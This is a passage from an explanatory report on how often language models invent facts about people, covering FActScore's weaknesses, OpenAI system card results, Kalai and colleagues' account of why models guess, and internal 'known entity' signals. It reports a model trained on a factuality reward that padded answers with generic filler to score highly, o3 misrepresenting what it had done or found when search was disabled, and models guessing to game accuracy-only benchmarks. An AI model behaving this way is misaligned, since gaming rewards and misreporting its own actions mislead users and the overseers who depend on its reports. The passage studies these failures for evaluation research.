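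The original FActScore partly protects against such mergers because it searches only the article on the person named in the prompt. The chemist's article doesn't mention handball, so the claim fails. A scorer that searches the whole web lacks this protection. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, one of the models trained by Amatya and colleagues suggested that the user might mean the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and described her career. This answer received 0.67 out of 1 for factuality under the score used in training.

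Facts within one sentence also depend on each other. When a model falsely claimed that the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared in a certain television programme, it also correctly stated that this was a television programme. Min and colleagues had their checkers label such facts irrelevant, because they don't belong in the biography if the main claim is false, but the automatic scorer can't apply this label.

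For ordinary errors, the case for scoring single facts rather than whole sentences is convincing, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences were only partly right and any verdict on the whole sentence would have been misleading. But the splitting of text into facts is unstable. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it returned identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

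### Gaps in the source

A true fact that Wikipedia omits lowers the score as much as an invented one. To see how often this happens, Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 unsupported facts from ChatGPT's biographies of obscure people. Three were true, including the title of a memoir by the campaigner Hibo Wardere, which was on Google Books but not Wikipedia. Min and colleagues concluded that Wikipedia covers most of what matters, but with a sample of 30, the share of unsupported facts that are true could plausibly be between 2% and 27%.

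The 2026 audit suggests a figure at the upper end of that range or beyond. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biography claims against both the web and the person's Wikipedia article. For the original Llama model, precision was 35% with the web as the source and 14% with Wikipedia. Their counts imply that the web supported roughly three in ten of the claims that Wikipedia did not. The training methods also ranked differently depending on the source.

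Shortcomings in Wikipedia's articles explain only part of this gap. Some of the extra claims that the web supported were probably general remarks that nobody would expect in an article about one person. The search within Wikipedia was also imperfect. Where two human checkers agreed with each other, they confirmed only 78% of its "unsupported" verdicts.

Min and colleagues define precision relative to a source the reader trusts and do not claim to measure truth, so a gap in Wikipedia does not make the score wrong. But a FActScore of 58% does not mean that 42% of the claims were invented, because a claim missing from Wikipedia may still be true and have a source elsewhere.

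### Facts of equal weight

A biography with 40 facts scores 97.5% whether its one error is a false criminal conviction or the wrong school. None of the methods described here would single out the accusations that led to the lawsuits in the previous section. Weighting all facts equally is practical, because otherwise someone would have to decide how much worse a false conviction is than a wrong school, and checkers would disagree.

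Trivial facts are the more common problem. Amatya and colleagues used a language model to remove supported claims that were irrelevant to the prompt. Such claims appeared in about two fifths of the biographies, and removing them lowered precision by 4 to 7 points. The true drop is probably smaller, because two people checked the removals and, among those they agreed on, confirmed only 55%.

Filler becomes a more serious problem when developers train a model on the score. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes such a method. Its reward includes a term for how well the answer serves the user, to discourage correct but irrelevant text. Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with this method, at first without that term. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider the climate and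 the soil. This answer earned 0.93 on the factuality part of the reward, almost as much as a perfect biography would. Adding the missing term made no measurable difference because it contributed little to the total reward. The researchers used only about a tenth of the original training steps, so their result doesn't show what the full method would do.

### A language model as the judge

An automatic scorer uses one language model to check another, and the checking model can make the same kind of mistake as the model it checks. Several of the scorers that Min and colleagues tried accepted the statement that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name. One of them did so even when given passages from his Wikipedia article, which describes him as Canadian.

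More often, the judge lacks the right evidence. In a sample of 30 wrong verdicts by the ChatGPT-based scorer, 70% involved passages that neither supported nor contradicted the fact. A checker may have to read a whole article to establish that an actor was not in a film, but the scorer is given only five extracts.

Two audits from autumn 2026 suggest that newer judges still make many errors, though not in the same direction. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) used GPT-4o to label claims from FActScore biographies and found that it missed about one unsupported claim in three, which makes scores based on such labels too high. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims that VeriScore had already judged, a third of them from texts other than biographies. Where the two people agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected,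 so its scores are, if anything, too low.

The human labels are also imperfect. The two people in that audit, both co-authors of the paper, agreed on only 78% of the claims, although they saw the same search results. Min and colleagues reported around 90% agreement between their paid checkers, who could consult all of Wikipedia. Some of the difference may come from the samples, since the 2026 audit deliberately included as many rejected claims as accepted ones.

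The best argument for automatic judges is that they are consistent enough to rank models even when the scores themselves are too high or too low, as the correlation of 0.99 in 2023 suggests. This argument works for models as far apart as GPT-4 and StableLM, but it is weaker for small differences. In the 2026 audit, changing the source of evidence moved the scores more than changing the training method did. A gap of a few points between two models therefore means little unless both were scored on the same people, with the same source and judge.

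## How often newer models invent facts about people

For models from 2025 and 2026, much of the evidence comes from system cards, documents in which developers describe a new model's training, tests and known risks. OpenAI's cards report several tests of invented facts about people. OpenAI chooses the questions, runs the tests and decides which results to publish. It has also changed the tests several times, so its figures are much better for comparing models within one test than for following a trend over the years.

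### PersonQA

PersonQA is OpenAI's in-house set of questions about people, with publicly available answers. OpenAI reports each model's accuracy (the share of questions it answers correctly) and hallucination rate (the share it answers incorrectly). The two usually add up to less than 100%, presumably because the model declined to answer the remaining questions.

As of April 2025, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) knew of no further published details about PersonQA. Without them, outsiders can't repeat the test or tell how famous the people in it are.

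OpenAI (2025) published the system card for two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini. Without web search, o3 answered 33% of the PersonQA questions incorrectly, about twice the 16% of its predecessor, o1, and o4-mini answered 48% incorrectly. The result made dozens of headlines, though Willison wasn't sure that it deserved them.

The model o3 also gave more correct answers than o1, 59% against 47%. OpenAI explains that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more correct and more incorrect ones. This fits the numbers, since o1 left about 37 of every 100 questions unanswered and o3 only 8. With those 29 additional answers, o3 had a net increase of 12 correct answers and 17 wrong ones. But this doesn't explain why o3 attempts questions that o1 would have declined, and OpenAI wrote that understanding the results would take more research.

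OpenAI explained o4-mini's hallucinations differently, saying that smaller models have less knowledge of the world and tend to hallucinate more. Less knowledge explains fewer correct answers, but it doesn't make wrong answers inevitable. An earlier small model, o3-mini, answered only 14.8% of the questions incorrectly.

OpenAI reported PersonQA results again that summer. In July, the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gave results with web search. In August, OpenAI tested two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download and run. The last column of the table is 100% minus the two published figures.

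| Model | Card | Web search | Correct | Wrong | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | April 2025 | No | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | April 2025 | No | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | No | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| o3 | July 2025 | Yes | 96.6% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Yes | 94.3% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| o4-mini | August 2025 | No | 35.6% | 36.1% | 28.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | No | 29.8% | 49.1% | 21.1% |
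| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | No | 15.5% | 53.2% | 31.3% |

Between April and August, o4-mini's accuracy hardly changed, but its share of wrong answers fell by 12 percentage points. The April card says figures for models already in use may vary slightly because OpenAI tests their latest versions. This drop is more than slight, and the August card's section on hallucinations doesn't explain it. Either the model or the test had changed. gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini appear to invent answers about equally often if the April figure for o4-mini is used, but their August figures are 13 points apart.

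The smallest model, gpt-oss-20b, gave more than three wrong answers for every correct one. This matters because people who run an open-weight model on their own computers may not connect it to a search tool.

OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after the gpt-oss models. The hallucinations section of its card has no PersonQA results, and neither does the same section in the cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

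### Biographies by GPT-5 and earlier models

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) tests longer answers, with prompts from FActScore and LongFact. The two halves of LongFact are LongFact-Objects, which asks about specific things such as people and places, and LongFact-Concepts, which covers broad ideas.

OpenAI replaced FActScore's original scorer with o3, which graded each answer in two steps. It first listed all the factual claims in the answer that were relevant to the prompt. Other instances of o3 then took the claims in batches of ten, searched the web and marked each claim true, false or unsure. OpenAI reports the share of claims that are wrong.

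Two charts from the card, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, give the following rates for reasoning models:

| Model | FActScore, no search | FActScore, search | LongFact-Objects, no search | LongFact-Objects, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
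| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8% | 2.1% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% | 9.6% | 4.1% |

At these rates, a biography with 40 claims would contain on average about ten errors if written by o3 without search, one or two if written by gpt-5-thinking without search, and fewer than one if written by gpt-5-thinking with search. Even at a rate of 1%, about a third of such biographies would contain at least one error if errors occurred independently. But one mistake often leads to another, so the errors would probably be concentrated in fewer biographies.

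OpenAI emphasises that gpt-5-thinking makes less than a fifth as many errors as o3, but o3 is a weak baseline. In the test without search, the two chat models, GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, had error rates between 5% and 7% on the biographies, roughly a quarter of o3's rate. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) also gives results for GPT-4.1, another model that answers without written reasoning. Its error rate on biographies was 6.7%, against 2.8% for GPT-5. On LongFact, GPT-4.1 did slightly better than GPT-5, with error rates of 0.7% against 1.0% on concepts and 1.1% against 1.2% on objects. GPT-5 was thus clearly better on biographies, but much of the fivefold improvement over o3 came from fixing a problem specific to o3 and o4-mini.

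The same comparison shows that written reasoning doesn't reliably prevent invented facts. A reasoning model can use its working to check a draft, but o3 and o4-mini made several times as many errors as chat models that wrote no working. Reasoning doesn't necessarily make biographies less accurate either, since gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini did better than both chat models in the test. Only the smallest version, gpt-5-thinking-nano, did worse. How OpenAI trained the models seems to have mattered more than whether they reasoned.

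OpenAI published the card and the developers' page on the same day, but they give different rates for GPT-5 on the same prompts, 3.7% and 2.8%. The developers' page specifies high reasoning effort, so a different setting may explain the gap. A one-point difference between two models therefore means very little when their rates come from separate pages.

### How far the biography scores can be trusted

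The 3.7% isn't comparable with ChatGPT's 2023 score of 58.3%, so the two figures don't show that errors fell from 42% to 4%. Min and colleagues counted every claim that Wikipedia didn't support as an error. OpenAI's grader could use the whole web, and the developers' page describes the result as the fraction of claims that are factually incorrect. If that wording is exact, claims marked "unsure" don't count as errors. A grader may mark an invented detail about an obscure person "unsure" because no page mentions it.

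The charts also don't show how many claims each biography contained or how often a model declined to write one, so a model could have lowered its error rate by writing less.

Another test in the card, which used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations with web search on, partly addresses this concern. According to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses contained at least one major error, compared with 22.0% for o3 and 20.6% for GPT-4o. gpt-5-thinking made nearly as many correct claims per response as o3 (7.2 compared with 7.7), so its lower error rate didn't come from leaving out most of the content. However, these conversations cover all subjects, and a model could behave differently when asked about a person.

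OpenAI compared the grader for the ChatGPT prompts, also a language model with web access, with people who assessed the same claims independently. The grader and the people agreed on 75% of the claims. OpenAI's staff examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch real errors that the people had missed. That is plausible, since checking claims is tedious, but OpenAI was judging its own grader.

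Grading mistakes matter more as error rates fall. If a grader wrongly rejects one correct claim in a hundred, a perfect biography will appear to have an error rate of about 1%, which is what gpt-5-thinking received with search. The gap between 24.2% and 3.7% is far too large for such mistakes to explain, but they could easily explain a gap between 1.0% and 0.8%.

The averages also combine famous and obscure people. Fame made a large difference in 2023, but OpenAI's charts don't break the rates down by it. If OpenAI used Min and colleagues' list, which has five equally large levels of fame, and the biographies were of similar length, gpt-5-thinking's error rate without search for the most obscure fifth would be at most about 18.5%, the rate if all its errors concerned them. That would be a great improvement on 2023, provided that few claims ended up as "unsure". But everyone on the list has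 a Wikipedia article, so little can be inferred from this limit about a local official or a private citizen who has none.

### Leaving questions unanswered

SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions about people and other topics, shows how much a model's number of wrong answers depends on how often it tries to answer. In the GPT-5 card's test without web search, o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22%. But the newer model guessed much less often, so it got only 26% wrong, compared with 75% for o4-mini. It left about half the questions unanswered, while o4-mini left almost none.

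The larger model changed less. For gpt-5-thinking, 55% of the answers were correct and 40% wrong, compared with 54% and 46% for o3.

One reason the rate of wrong answers (40%) is so much higher than the rate of false claims in biographies (3.7%) is that a model writing a biography can leave details out. It can cover the person's profession and best-known work without naming their secondary school. If someone asks for the school, the model has to name one or decline to answer. A low error rate on biographies therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer to a specific question about the same person.

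Some questions have no correct answer because they assume something false, like the request for a biography of Marcus that mentioned his pet. AbstentionBench is a collection of unanswerable, ill-posed and underspecified questions. The GPT-5 card reports that gpt-5-thinking declined 53% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44% for the older o3.

OpenAI writes that it trained GPT-5 to invent less when it relies on internal knowledge, but the card's section on hallucinations doesn't describe the training method. Outsiders can't separate the method's effect from the other changes between o3 and GPT-5. Methods that researchers have published in full have looked weaker on biographies. Amatya and colleagues tried five on a small Llama model, and the one with the highest precision achieved it by having the model write almost nothing. A method that fails on a small model might still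 work on a large one, because a large model has more facts to draw on once it stops guessing.

Anthropic has also published figures that separate wrong answers from unanswered questions. In *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's digest of the company's Claude Mythos Preview card gives results for 100Q-Hard, a test of general factual knowledge. This 2026 model answered 60.1% of the questions correctly and gave uncertain responses to 12.9%, which leaves about 27% wrong. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right.

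The digest also gives Mythos Preview's accuracy on two broader tests. It scored 70.2% on SimpleQA Verified, Google's revised version of SimpleQA, and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience, which covers 42 economically relevant fields. These figures alone don't show how often the model invents answers, because the other 30% could be wrong answers, admissions that it didn't know, or a mixture. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini had almost the same accuracy, but one gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the other.

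### What web search corrects

Web search had a larger effect than most changes of model. It reduced o3's wrong answers on PersonQA from 33% to 2.4%, and its false claims in FActScore biographies from 24.2% to 5.7%. Without search, o4-mini made far more errors in biographies than o3, but with search it made slightly fewer. A small model with search can often look up facts it lacks, so the difference in stored knowledge matters much less.

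Even so, o3 with search made more errors in biographies than in short answers. The tests differ in other ways too, but one likely reason is that a short question specifies exactly what to look up. A biography contains dozens of claims, and the model may search for some of them and write the rest from what it learned in training.

Search is on by default in ChatGPT, but OpenAI notes that many requests through its API, which other companies use to build its models into their own products, don't use it. A biography from one of these products may have the higher error rate even though it comes from the same model.

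Search looks especially effective on PersonQA because the questions are about publicly available facts, so there should be a page to find for each one. Search helps less when there is little or nothing to find, as PerplexityAI's 2023 scores for obscure people suggest.

A model should say so when a search finds nothing. OpenAI tested a similar situation for the GPT-5 card by disabling the browsing tool or making it return errors. o3 misrepresented what it had done or found in 61% of its responses, and gpt-5-thinking did so in 11%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simpler version of this test, in which the search tool is missing and a model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed ten times as often as Astra. Riehl ran into the same problem with ChatGPT in 2023. Newer models seem much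 less likely to answer as if a failed search had worked, but OpenAI designed these tests to provoke failures, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

A search can also return a page about the wrong person, as happened with Jeffery Battle, and the cited page will then seem to confirm the claim. Only someone who compares other details, such as age or profession, will notice the mistake. The published averages for PersonQA and FActScore don't show how often models confuse people with similar names.

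A page about the right person may itself be wrong. The ChatGPT agent scored lower than o3 on SimpleQA, even though both could search. OpenAI investigated and found cases in which the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible flaws in the answer key, including places where Wikipedia may be inaccurate. A model that repeated Wikipedia would have scored better on those questions. Once accuracy exceeds 90%, mistakes in the answer key may make up a considerable part of the remaining errors.

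Citations help readers only if they lead to a real page that supports the claim, and in 2023 PerplexityAI's citations were no sign of accuracy. Without web access, a model can also invent the citation. In a test described by a news report that Human Progress republished, models wrote reviews of scientific literature. GPT-5 without internet access fabricated or muddled half as many citations as GPT-4o, but still got 39% of its citations wrong. A list of sources may therefore make a biography written without web access look better researched without making it more reliable.

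OpenAI's deep research tool searches the web and writes a report with references. In February 2025, Willison wrote that its readers can catch most invented facts by following the references, but can't easily notice what the searches failed to find. For example, a biography might correctly cite an article about a politician's arrest but omit her acquittal because the search didn't find the later report. The biography would contain no invented facts and could receive a perfect FActScore, but it would seriously mislead the reader.

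### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's later cards still report factual errors, but mostly not errors about people specifically. According to AIgazine, the card for GPT-5.2 gives results for prompts that resemble ChatGPT conversations. The reasoning version of GPT-5.2 made incorrect claims at a rate of 0.8%, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5. The share of responses with at least one major error was 5.8% for GPT-5.2, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 7.3% for GPT-5. GPT-5.2 did best on both measures, but GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5.

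These figures also show why results from different cards shouldn't be plotted on one graph. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that 4.5% of claims by the reasoning version of GPT-5 were incorrect and 4.8% of its responses contained a major error, also on prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations. In the later figures, the first rate is about a quarter of the August rate, but the second is about 50% higher. A better model would have lowered both, so if AIgazine reports the numbers correctly, OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the grading or the way it counts claims.

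By 2026 OpenAI was using a different test. The company removed identifying details from ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models, then had newer models respond to those conversations. It measured how often a new response contained any error and how often it repeated the reported one. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported ones much less often. Larger models also tended to do better than smaller ones.

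The same card also describes OpenAI's simulation of how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave in everyday ChatGPT use, which appears to have predicted more fabricated facts than for GPT-5.5. OpenAI didn't consider this a serious risk, because such fabrications were very rare overall and the model that judged them was less precise in this category. Both reasons are sensible, but given the simulation result, the "slightly fewer errors" on reported conversations are weak evidence that the model invents less in general.

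The improvement was larger for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. The card reports substantially fewer factual errors than for GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings, and significantly fewer repetitions of errors that users had reported.

This test is useful because it covers errors that mattered enough for someone to report. But it consists of questions that earlier models got wrong, which favours newer ones. Suppose two models guess equally often, and a conversation enters the test because the first one guessed wrong. The second will sometimes guess right, and when it guesses wrong, it may well choose a different wrong answer. It will look better on both measures without being more reliable. If most of the conversations came from models older than GPT-5.6 Sol, this effect can't explain all of Astra's advantage, because it would favour Astra and GPT-5.6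 Sol about equally.

Users can also report only the errors they notice. Someone who asks ChatGPT about an unfamiliar local official probably can't tell that her birthplace is wrong, so conversations about little-known people are likely to be scarce in this test. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, because it chose cases in which models are especially likely to make mistakes.

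## Why a model guesses instead of saying it does not know

On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini avoided many wrong answers by leaving about half the questions unanswered. Other models rarely decline, even when the prompt invites them to. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to give the date only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

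Their September 2025 paper explains such answers in two steps. Pretraining produces a model that states a date even when it has no information about it, and the usual tests then give developers a reason not to train the model out of this. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, at Georgia Tech. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues revised the argument for the journal Nature in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) and added an experiment on four newer models. They also found that the problem remained. In November 2025 they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for, and all three were wrong. Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not match the initials.

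### Errors from error-free text

The first step is to assume, generously, that the training text contains no false statements. A model could then avoid producing any by answering "I don't know" to everything or by only reciting documents from its training data. But such a model would be useless at predicting new text, which is the purpose of pretraining.

To show that a model that predicts well will still make errors, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and false. Half the statements in this task come from the training text, and the other half are random picks from all the plausible falsehoods. Any language model can do the sorting. If there are |E| plausible falsehoods, a statement counts as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as false otherwise. A model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

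`err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ`

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_iiv is the share of statements it misclassifies as valid or invalid ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is and is close to zero after ordinary pretraining.

If a model has never seen a local official's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over the year, the true date gets 1/365, the same as every false one. The model can't tell which date is true, so almost every date it writes is false. Correct spelling is different because it follows patterns that the model can learn from other words.

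### Facts that appear only once

In 2024, Vempala and Adam Kalai published a theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* stating that after pretraining, a model should invent facts at a rate at least equal to the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The 2025 paper extends the theorem to cover questions from a user and the answer "I don't know", which the 2024 version left out.

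The theorem rests on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are each the only mention of a person's birthday, then about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthday the text never gives, and the model can only guess those dates. The facts that appear once therefore indicate how many others are missing, and are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.

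Kalai and colleagues call the share of facts that appear once the singleton rate, sr. Their bound for a training set of N statements is:

`err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ`

The term min|E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The bound holds with probability at least 99%.

If a training set has 100 million birthday statements and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, the singleton rate is 20%. The bound's second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5, so a perfectly calibrated model gives a false date at least 18% of the time. The paper rounds this to "at least 20%", which is fair for very large training sets. With one million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to almost 12 points and the guaranteed minimum falls below 8%. The paper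 also proves that a calibrated model's error rate can be close to the singleton rate, about 20.1% in the larger example, so there is little room to improve the bound for calibrated models.

The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If the other 80 million statements were all about the same million celebrities, people with a single mention would make up 95% of everyone in the data. The error rate also depends on users asking about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Someone who asks only about obscure people should expect far more errors than the bound suggests.

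The theorem also assumes that each correct answer is random and unrelated to the others, that it can be written in only one way, and that the training text contains no mistakes. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the training text does contain mistakes or when users ask about different people. The assumption of randomness is more restrictive. It suits birthdays well, but a model can use a person's name to guess their birthplace or native language at better than chance.

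Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's biographies were much less accurate for obscure people than for famous ones, which fits the theorem. But this wasn't a test of the bound, because they tested models after post-training and nobody had counted how often each fact appeared in the training data. A 2026 study by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences gives more direct support. It compared hallucinations with the singleton rate and calibration, and according to Kalai and colleagues, it largely corroborates the predicted relationship.

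### Why good calibration does not help

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. The term δ in the bounds measures calibration in a weaker sense. For all the statements to which the model gives more than a certain probability, δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their actual frequency in text. If the total were too high or too low, scaling these probabilities down or up would improve the model's predictions, so pretraining tends to remove the difference. Measurements OpenAI published in 2023 show GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and less so after further training.

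When a base model invents a date, calibration is part of the cause. A model with no information about the date represents that accurately by giving every day of the year a probability of 1/365, but the software then picks one date, and the reader sees only that date.

The proof's bound holds however much "I don't know" is added to the training text, because people write it when they lack the information themselves, and those are not the same questions that the model can't answer. An obituary writer knows the date of birth and states it, so a model that imitates obituaries will also state a date, even when it doesn't know the right one.

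Kalai and colleagues write in a summary on OpenAI's website that invented facts are still not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Their paper describes a system that would never invent anything. It answers from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. By the first inequality, such a system must be badly calibrated in the sense of δ. A chat model that declines whenever it lacks a fact would likewise have to depart from the probabilities it learned in pretraining, and post-training would have to make that change.

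Some tests measure calibration by asking the model how confident it is in each answer. These tests don't measure how often the model invents facts. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answered every question wrongly, and gave its confidence as 0% each time, would have no calibration error.

### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Post-training reduces the number of invented facts, but many remain. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

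Under this rule, a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while declining earns nothing. Over 3,650 officials, a model that always guesses blindly would earn about ten points and give about 3,640 false birthdays, which do not lower its score. A better-informed guess earns more on average, and no guess scores lower than declining.

The researchers examined ten widely used tests from four leaderboards in June 2025 to see how common such grading is. Nine of them graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with problems such as hallucinations, so an invented answer might score higher than "I don't know".

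A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how this affects rankings. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, first with the questions alone and then with an added instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers earn credit.

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
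| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini would rank first on a leaderboard that reports only accuracy. GPT-5-mini took the lead when the prompt told it to guess. Its correct answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its wrong ones by about 56, so fewer than one in ten of the additional answers were right. Most of the questions GPT-5-mini had declined were ones it would have gotten wrong, but ranking by accuracy alone had penalized it for declining.

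The argument also depends on test scores affecting how models are built. Kalai and colleagues write that developers in effect optimise for these scores when they choose data, designs and training methods. This is plausible, since companies advertise the scores, but the paper doesn't measure how much the scores influence those choices. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a more direct way for scoring to shape a model. In post-training, developers often use a reward model, a program that scores the answers of the model being trained. If confident and fluent answers tend to score well, training will favour them whether or not they are true.

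### A price for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, then:

`expected score = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)`

This is zero when p equals t and positive when p is higher, so answering raises the expected score only above the threshold. The table lists the expected scores of a blind birthday guess and two better-informed answers.

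| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Blind guess (1/365) | 60% confidence | 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.99 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.99 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.97 | −3.00 | −1.00 |

The 2025 paper prints a cost of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.

American SAT exams used to penalise wrong answers, and several Indian entrance exams have done so too. The new part of the proposal is stating the penalty in the question. No single threshold suits every purpose, since a wrong guess matters little in a pub quiz and a lot on a sign giving the capacity of a lift. If the penalty is unstated, a model loses points for being more or less cautious than the test's designers had in mind. Stating it lets the same model do well at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is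 high enough, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. Testers can check for this by counting right and wrong answers at each threshold, without asking the model for a probability.

They also want these rules in the main tests rather than in separate hallucination tests, which leaderboards seldom include. If a model loses points on nine tests for saying it does not know, it gains little from a tenth test that rewards this answer.

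The rule suits short questions better than biographies. To include biographies in their theory, Kalai and colleagues count any text with at least one falsehood as an error, though they acknowledge that degrees of error would be more natural. If a biography makes 40 independent claims and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 67%. With a threshold of 75%, a model following the rule would refuse to write the biography, which would be unhelpful. Applying the rule to each claim would work better, since the model could leave out an uncertain birthday and still state the person's profession.

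### Signals inside the model

A model can only decline to answer at the right moments if something in its internal activity distinguishes the facts it can recall from those it can't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google.

They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the model about details of each, such as a player's birthplace. If it got at least two details right, they classed the item as known. If it got everything wrong, they classed it as unknown, and they discarded the rest. They then used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature, they compared how often it was active on the last token of known names and unknown names.

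Some features were active almost only on one group, and the best of them did so for all four types. One responded to "LeBron James" and "Michael Jordan". Another responded to "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist, and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The clearest features were in the model's middle layers, roughly when it has processed the name but not yet produced an answer.

A feature can be active alongside a behaviour without causing it. To test for causation, the researchers asked the chat version of the smaller, two-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown items while artificially strengthening one feature at a time. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every question, while strengthening the "known" feature made it refuse slightly less often than normal. Preventing the model from using the "unknown" feature sharply reduced refusals.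 The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the "known" feature. It also refused a question about a famous player when they strengthened the "unknown" feature.

The researchers found these features in the base model, before it was trained to decline questions. Post-training apparently linked this existing signal to refusal. This fits the first half of Kalai and colleagues' account, in which a base model has information about its own uncertainty but produces a date anyway.

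This evidence has limits. The interventions added about twice as much activity as the model normally has at that point, so they show that the features can control refusals but not how often they do so in ordinary use. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The model may also have guessed some items in the "known" group by luck.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a related mechanism in which a model refuses to answer by default, but a familiar name switches off the refusal. This would explain errors about people who are only moderately well known. The name appears often enough in the training data to switch off the refusal, but the fact the user wants does not appear often enough for the model to recall it.

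If models have such signals, it is puzzling that they so often answer anyway. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model wrote its first token, they compared its score for the most likely token that begins an answer with its score for the most likely token that begins a phrase such as "Don't know". They predicted that the model would answer if the first score was higher. The prediction matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

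The difference between the two scores was usually smaller for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models had information about which questions were answerable. On average, though, the answering token still scored higher for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

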